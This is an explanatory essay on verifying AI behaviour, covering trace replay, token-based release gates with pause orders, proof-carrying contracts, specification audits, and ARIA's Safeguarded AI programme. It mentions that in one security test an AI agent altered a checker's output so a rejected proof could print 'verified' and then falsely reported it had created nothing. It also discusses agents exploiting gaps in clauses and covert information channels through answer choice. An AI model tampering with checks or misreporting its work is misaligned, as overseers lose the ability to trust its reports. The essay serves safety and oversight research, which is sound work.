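In one of their examples, a manager may complete a transaction only after every participant has reported that it is ready. The model keeps a set of the names of participants that have reported, but a programmer might just count the messages. If one participant sends its message twice, the count reaches the total too early and the manager completes the transaction while another participant is still working. The model does not allow that step, so the replay fails.

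Replay found mismatches in every system tested. Some were errors in the code. Others occurred because the model was too strict, or because the code did in one step what the model did in two. A failed replay therefore needs investigation, but does not by itself prove that the code has a bug.

A log with few details passes the check too easily. At the extreme, a log that records only the number of steps fits any run of that length. Leaving out details also makes the search longer. For a 90-step log with 16 participants, the search covered 91 states when the log was complete and at least 557,000 when it contained only event names.

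A successful replay covers only the runs in the log. Engineers can also generate runs from the model and make the real program follow them. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) uses this method and acknowledges that it can miss program behavior that the model does not describe.

### A release gate built on replay

In *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, Deepak Soni combines replay with an exhaustive check of the model. A control component issues a token for each action it allows, and nothing takes effect without a matching token. A program visited all 291 reachable states of the model and found none that broke any of three rules: no action without a valid token, no second use of a token, and no action after a supervisor's order to pause or stop.

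A checker that finds no violations may be broken. Philipp describes a test by AI agents that reported no differences between files because it had the wrong file names and compared no files. Soni guards against this by giving the checker three faulty models and failing the release if it doesn't reject all of them. The checker found a violation in each. The shortest violation took 4 steps in the model where actions could bypass the control component, 5 where a token worked twice, and 8 where an action could follow a pause.

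The three faulty models show that the checker can detect three particular mistakes, but not that 291 states are enough. If the model has at most two tokens, for instance, it cannot reveal a fault that occurs only when three are active. Soni calls the result a bounded proof and plans to replace it with inductive invariants, which would cover systems of any size.

In the replay test, the model accepted a million synthetic traces of legal behaviour and rejected one illegal trace, constructed by Soni, in which an action bypassed the control component. The million acceptances suggest that the test rarely raises false alarms on traces like these. But if the traces came from a generator that follows the model's own rules, they don't show whether the running code follows them. Only traces from the running system can test that. Soni's release process replays those too, but the million did not include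 any.

One rejected trace is also weak evidence about how many illegal traces the test would catch. Even a test that catches only one illegal trace in 20 could have rejected this one, especially since Soni chose an obvious violation.

Soni reran the checks over six further releases, as the test suite grew from 122 to 563 tests, and the original rules held without change. He acknowledges that all these results come from his own tests. The monitors in the live system sample events instead of checking every one.

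### Recorded reasons and irreversible acts

A trace may include the proposer's explanation of its proposal. The entry is evidence that the model produced those words, but the explanation may not be the real reason for the proposal, or even true. In one of Philipp's security tests, an agent changed the function that prints a checker's verdict so that it could print "verified" for a rejected proof. In its final report, the agent wrote that it had created nothing. Similarly, a logged approval shows that someone used an account to approve an action but, as Zhao notes, not what that person understood.

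Finding a violation in the trace also comes too late for some actions. If the travel agent had sent the passport to the fraudster, the family could use the trace to find the address and warn the authorities, but they could not retrieve the passport's contents. A bank may reverse a payment, so checking the trace each evening might be enough for small purchases. An action that nobody can reverse has to be checked before it happens. Cirstea and colleagues leave for future work a version of their replay test that runs alongside the program and blocks any step the model does not allow.

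## From a checked model to the real world

When a trace replays without a mismatch, the recorded readings fit the model. The battery's owner cares about the charge in the battery itself, and a guarantee about that needs further premises. The invariant holds in the world at every moment if the system starts in a state that satisfies it and:

- the checker is sound
- the transition model includes everything that can happen
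- the readings are accurate, or wrong by no more than the checker allows for
- the fallback keeps the invariant true whenever it takes over
- the proposer has no other way to act.

Even then, the result is safe only if the invariant captures what people want.

A false premise does not by itself cause a violation. A battery with a faulty checker may stay within its limits for years if the proposer never proposes anything extreme. But the owner can no longer expect the battery to stay within its limits with every proposer.

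If engineers give each of the five premises a 1% chance of being false, and the invariant a 1% chance of being the wrong one, the chance of at least one failure is at most 6%, whether or not the failures are independent. The system is therefore safe with probability at least 94%. Reducing the checker's chance of failure from 1% to one in a billion raises this lower bound only to about 95%.

### Breaking the premises one at a time

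Suppose the checker's code drops the decimals before it compares two numbers. The battery holds 9 kilowatt-hours and the model proposes adding 1.9. The checker reduces the total from 10.9 to 10 and accepts the proposal. A fault in a proof kernel can similarly cause it to accept false proofs.

The transition model can be wrong even when the checker's arithmetic is right. Suppose the owner installs a solar panel that adds as much as 1 kilowatt-hour each hour, and nobody updates the model. If the battery's charge is 9 kilowatt-hours, the checker calculates that adding 1 gives 10, but with the panel the charge could reach 11 by the end of the hour.

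Engineers can add the panel to the model, but then leaving the battery idle is no longer a sufficient fallback. The panel could charge an idle battery from 9.5 to 10.5 within the hour, so the fallback has to discharge the battery or disconnect the panel.

The engineers' proof for a fallback that discharges into the public grid was correct for a model in which the grid always accepts power. The real grid can't accept power during a power cut, so if the cut comes on a sunny day when the battery is nearly full, the energy has nowhere to go.

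Even with an accurate meter, the checker can make a mistake if it uses an old reading. Suppose the meter's connection fails just after it reports 8 kilowatt-hours, and the controller then adds 1. An hour later the checker still uses the old reading and accepts a proposal to add 2, which brings the charge to 11. Storing the time with each reading lets the checker reject readings that are too old.

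The proposer may also be able to influence the charger through a route that nobody thought of as a connection. Suppose the battery's app shows the model's advice to the owner, who can start the charger by hand. If the battery is storing 9 kilowatt-hours and the owner follows advice to add 2, the charge exceeds the limit although the checker never received a proposal. A check inside the charger would cover this case, because every command goes through the charger, whoever gives it.

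The owner can still come to harm when all five premises hold. Suppose the owner relies on a medical device that needs 3 kilowatt-hours during a power cut. The invariant allows any charge from 0 to 10, so the model may sell all the stored energy on the evening before a storm. Ciliberto and colleagues give a similar example, in which a travel contract requires a flight and a hotel but does not require their dates and destinations to match, so an agent can obey every clause and book a useless trip.

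### What the records have to mean

In Proof-Carrying Contracts, an agent must supply a proof with each tool call, and the clauses apply to the Airlock's records. Ciliberto and colleagues call obeying the clauses "compliance" and distinguish it from safety in the world. If the records show spending within the budget, the family is compliant, even if the hotel charged more than the records show.

Two further conditions connect compliance to safety. Write w for the actual situation, s for the records, and ρ(w, s) for the statement that the records describe the situation correctly. C(s) means that the records satisfy the clauses, and Safe(w) means that the family has the protection it wanted. Fidelity requires that if ρ holds when an operation starts, it holds at every moment until the operation ends. Adequacy requires:

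If ρ(w, s) and C(s), then Safe(w).

The proof is short. The records describe the world when the contract starts, and fidelity keeps them correct through each operation. The earlier theorem shows that the clauses hold throughout. Adequacy then implies Safe(w) at every moment until the contract closes.

A correct description can be deliberately cautious. In a payment ledger, the Airlock reserves an amount before it sends any payment instruction, and the argument for safety is a chain of inequalities:

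actual charges ≤ instructions sent ≤ amounts reserved ≤ budget

If a room costs 500 euros and fees could add 40, the Airlock reserves 540. The family may pay less, and the record is still correct because it is only an upper bound. The proof checker enforces the last inequality. The middle one depends on the Airlock's code and its control of the payment credentials, and the first depends on the payment service.

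Fidelity also depends on whether a record describes a past event or a current state. If the hotel cancels on 4 May, "the hotel confirmed the room on 3 May" is still true, but "the room is booked" becomes false. A designer can make fidelity easier to achieve by recording only past events, but adequacy then becomes harder, because someone has to show that a past confirmation is enough to ensure the family gets a room.

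Even when a tool's reading is correct, relying on it may require a guarantee about another system. Suppose an agent must answer every message, and a tool correctly reports that the mailbox is empty. A message could still be waiting for an answer unless the mail service never deletes unanswered messages.

An agent that can act outside the Airlock may break both fidelity and the tool models. If it changes the world without updating the records, the records become false, and adding outcomes to a tool's model cannot repair that. Isolation prevents both failures, but Ciliberto and colleagues point out that it is not strictly necessary. An agent may keep some direct access if the models account for everything it could do with that access and the clauses still hold.

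### Who answers for each premise

Before signing, the parties can list the premises that remain, with the evidence for each, the party responsible and the agreed response to a failure. Ciliberto and colleagues distinguish four ways to deal with a premise: prove it from more specific premises, assign it to someone, reduce the risk with tests or monitoring, or accept the risk. For the travel contract, the list might include:

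| Premise | Who answers for it | Possible support |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot act outside the Airlock | The Airlock's provider | Sandbox and access controls |
| The Airlock reserves money before sending an instruction | The payment module's developer | Proof about the code |
| Charges never exceed the instructions | The payment service | Its commitment, checked against statements |
| Each recorded reply is authentic and matches its request | The developer and operator of the receiving code | Authentication and tests |
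| The hotel keeps confirmed rooms | The hotel | Its commitment |
| The clauses cover what the family cares about | The family and the agency | Review before signing, with some risk accepted |

Ciliberto and colleagues offer such assignments as illustrations and have not tested them in practice. They also warn that a promise to take responsibility for a failure is not evidence that the failure is unlikely. For example, a payment service that refunds overcharges may still overcharge often.

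The parties may also want something that harms others. A mechanism that makes agreements reliable also makes harmful agreements reliable, including threats. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that some contracts might need extra approval or disclosure, but leave open who should decide which contracts to allow.

### An audit of 161 specifications

CLEVER, a benchmark for programs with proofs, gives some idea of how often careful people write the wrong specification. Each of its 161 short programming problems has an English description and a formal specification that a person wrote in Lean. The system under test is given the description, writes its own specification, and must prove it equivalent to the human one. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the human specification.

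In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three AI agents on these 161 problems and found arguably erroneous human specifications in 80. They counted a specification as erroneous if it contradicted the English description or the test cases. In another 13 problems, the description allowed a second reasonable reading that the benchmark would reject. Errors in other fixed parts made 4 problems impossible. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all these findings.

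The human-written specifications tended to be too permissive, for example by not constraining what a program does with invalid input. The sorting checker that tests only for order is also too permissive. A valid proof can show that a program meets such a specification even though the program is wrong.

Finding the proofs was a smaller obstacle. In CLEVER's original evaluation, the best systems completed 1 of the 161 problems from start to finish. The best agent in the audit completed 59 by the same standard, and up to 96.2% of the problems whose premises were sound. As provers improve, specification errors will account for a larger share of the remaining failures.

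CLEVER's problems come from short programming exercises, and its error rate may not apply elsewhere. A specification for a hospital or a road could well be worse, because someone specifying an exercise at least has a precise description and some test cases to check the specification against.

### Testing a specification

The easiest method is to generate many inputs automatically and look for one that exposes a fault. An earlier study that tested CLEVER's specifications this way flagged 18 of the 161, 16 of them because they constrained the output too little. Another study tested programs written by the AI model GPT-5.2 and checked by people. For 10 problems, it found inputs on which the program violated the specification. These figures are far below 80, but the studies looked for different faults, so the gap does not measure exactly how much random testing misses.

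A second method is to write another specification independently and try to prove it equivalent to the first. In the first run with Claude Opus 4.6, the agent proved equivalence for 59 problems. It attributed the mismatch to the human specification alone for 66 problems, to its own alone for 9, and to both for 1. It concluded that both readings were reasonable for 22, and it ran out of time on the other 4. A failed proof usually pointed to something a person should check.

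Equivalence works less well as a pass criterion. Over several runs, Claude produced an arguably valid specification for 98.8% of the problems but proved equivalence for only 41.6%. The agents judged validity, and Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's judgements. The equivalence test can also pass when it shouldn't, because any two specifications that no program can meet accept nothing and are therefore equivalent. A designer can rule this out by also proving that some output satisfies the specification, just as the one-step obligation requires at least one outcome.

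Sosso and colleagues also asked Claude to list all the reasonable readings of 105 problems. It produced 290 specifications, and 15 of them, covering 11 problems, matched the human version. Listing the possible readings rarely recovered the one the problem's author intended, so someone still has to ask the author.

Trying to prove a statement can reveal unstated assumptions. *AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) translated a large part of statistical learning theory into about 30,000 lines of Lean. People planned the proofs and an AI agent wrote them, over about 500 hours of supervised work. The proofs had to state conditions that textbooks routinely leave out, such as that the averages in a theorem exist. This method finds a missing condition if the proof fails without it, but it doesn't detect a provable statement that means the wrong thing.

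Designers can also test a specification with a controller they know to be bad. The cruise control that always accelerates had a valid safety proof, which revealed that the model was wrong. Ciliberto and colleagues propose AI agents that would draft the clauses, explain them in ordinary language and search for results that comply but look wrong, such as a flight and a hotel in different cities. They have not evaluated the idea. The CLEVER audit is encouraging because its agents found many real errors, but those agents had an English description to compare with. An agent that has only the family's stated wishes may not notice one they never mentioned.

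### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed applying this design to AI systems much more capable than those of the time. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an independently checkable proof that an output meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee may be a bound on a probability, such as a chance of a blackout below one in a million per year.

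Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, argued that testing can't give comparable assurance. Evaluators ask a model a finite set of questions, and if they find no unsafe answers, they still learn little about the questions they didn't ask or about what happens when other software calls the model repeatedly. Dalrymple wanted a bound that holds for every member of an infinite family of starting conditions. He proposed a "gatekeeper", built with AI, that would keep an autonomous system within agreed limits and require proofs that a small verified program can check.

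Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, also argues for proof because a powerful AI may find and exploit any weakness left in a system, so a complex system without a proof is probably unsafe. This is a strong argument against relying on tests. But such an AI could also look for weaknesses in the proof's premises, which the proof does not remove. Ciliberto and colleagues observe that an agent optimising within the clauses exploits exactly the differences between the clauses and the intended protection.

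The proposal could also help parties that distrust each other. A company could give a regulator or a rival a proof that it had respected a limit, such as a cap on the computing used to train a model, and the recipient could check the proof without taking the company's word. The recipient would still need evidence that the proof applied to the company's real computers.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

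Andrew Dickson objects that a proof is about a model of the world, and that nobody can model the most serious dangers well enough for the proof to mean much. Braking follows a simple formula, but bodies, economies and societies do not, and their future may depend on details that no one can measure. In his example, nobody can prove that a DNA synthesis machine's products are harmless, because whether a virus is dangerous depends on how the whole human body reacts to it.

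Nora Ammann, another co-author of the proposal, replies that a model can support a guarantee without being exact. For example, a model can correctly place a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. The model must include everything that could happen, but it can also include much that could not. For the virus, she suggests ruling out entry into human cells, which every infection needs. This would be easier than simulating a body, though it would also forbid some useful gene therapies. Omohundro suggests a simpler approach, in which an expert board could approve a list of safe sequences and the machine would make nothing else.

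Both answers replace the statement that Dickson thinks is unprovable with a stricter one that may be provable. The machine can check a list as easily as the battery's checker adds two numbers, but the proof then does not show that the sequences are harmless, which the board has to judge. Ruling out cell entry requires a model that covers every way into a cell, so Dickson's doubt still applies on a smaller scale.

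A model can also allow for so many possibilities that the checker approves nothing. If the car's checker had to assume that a pedestrian could appear anywhere at any moment, it would never let the car move. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether bounds exist that are both true and tight enough to allow useful action. Ammann expects AI to help people write models with such bounds for far more complex systems than they can manage today. She mentions a table-tennis robot that learned in simulation, where three extra springs adequately modelled the bat's soft rubber. The example shows that a simple model can be useful, but nobody had certified how large its error could be, so it is weak evidence for guarantees.

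Ammann also suggests limiting how long each guarantee has to last. The system could run for a fixed period and then shut down or switch to a safe mode unless someone verifies it again. Meanwhile, a monitor would compare events with the model's predictions and hand control to a backup if they diverged. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, approves of monitoring but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. He is wrong, because the guarantee assumes that the model is accurate, and the monitor tests that assumption. But the monitor may detect an error too late.

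His other criticism, which is harder to answer, is that advocates refer to well-understood, closed domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but to advanced AI in general when they argue that it is important. Ammann accepts that the approach does not suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular people do. She recommends it for electricity grids, supply chains and critical software, and argues that many narrow applications could together cover a lot. In his thesis, Dalrymple hoped that AI with such guarantees would help make the remaining risks acceptable within 15 years, and would yield more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. Neither side has shown how much valuable work the method can do.

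The premise that the proposer has no other way to act is especially hard to satisfy when people read the AI's output. A very capable system might influence them through its answers, and another critic of the proposal doubts that anyone can write a sound model of human psychology. Ammann's remedy is to require a proof that each answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give the answer or withhold it, and this choice conveys at most one bit of information.

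Most practical problems have many good answers. If 1,024 schedules for a power grid are acceptable, the AI's choice among them can carry 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A thousand such choices could carry 10,000 bits, enough for a short letter. Designers could require the cheapest schedule, with a fixed rule for ties, but the AI would then have to prove that no cheaper schedule exists, which is usually much harder than proving that one schedule is safe. Ammann would accept a limit on the number of bits where a unique answer isn't achievable.

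### The Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has tested parts of the proposal since mid-2024 in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple designed it to answer three doubts: that nobody can specify real-world safety, that AI meeting such a specification would not be competitive, and that nobody would use it. The programme was to build modelling and proof tools, train controllers that a verifier could certify, and deploy at least one of them.

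Nine teams began work on applications. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), one team planned to use reinforcement learning to coordinate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the British grid. Grid operators had not adopted such methods because they lacked safety guarantees. Another team, working on pharmaceutical supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models. In mid-2026 it was still working with companies to build and test systems.

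In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that leading models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire most of the needed skills anyway. He thought it more likely than not that no applicant for the next phase would have succeeded. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools.

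ARIA then dropped a planned second round of applications in physical systems and prioritised cybersecurity, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. The first-round projects continue to their scheduled end. A call for proposals that closed on 1 July 2026 sought teams to build and verify security-critical components, and other teams to attack them. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became technical adviser. In January 2026, Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* reported Dalrymple's view that the science needed to make AI reliable was unlikely to arrive in time, so the next best option was to control and limit the harm.

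The change of direction partly fits Dickson's objection, since programmers can describe software far more exactly than anyone can describe a society. But ARIA's stated reason was the speed of AI progress, not a failure to model physical systems, and because the round was cancelled, whether such systems can be modelled well enough remains largely untested. Verification also has a better record in software. In an earlier American military programme, verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter that can carry a crew. The proofs took a lot of human work, which AI may now reduce.

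Ammann's updated thesis, in *Safeguarded AI*, also lowers the programme's political ambitions. The programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers, but by May 2026 she judged such agreement unlikely to come in time. The programme now aims to make society more resilient and is due to end in late 2027.

Ammann expects that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust will rest increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. ARIA is therefore also funding ways for people to write and audit both, using AI to draft them and look for edge cases. This means an untrusted model helps write the one part of the design that the checker cannot protect. Ammann acknowledges that AI's usefulness here still depends on how aligned and reliable it is, and lists this among the programme's open questions.
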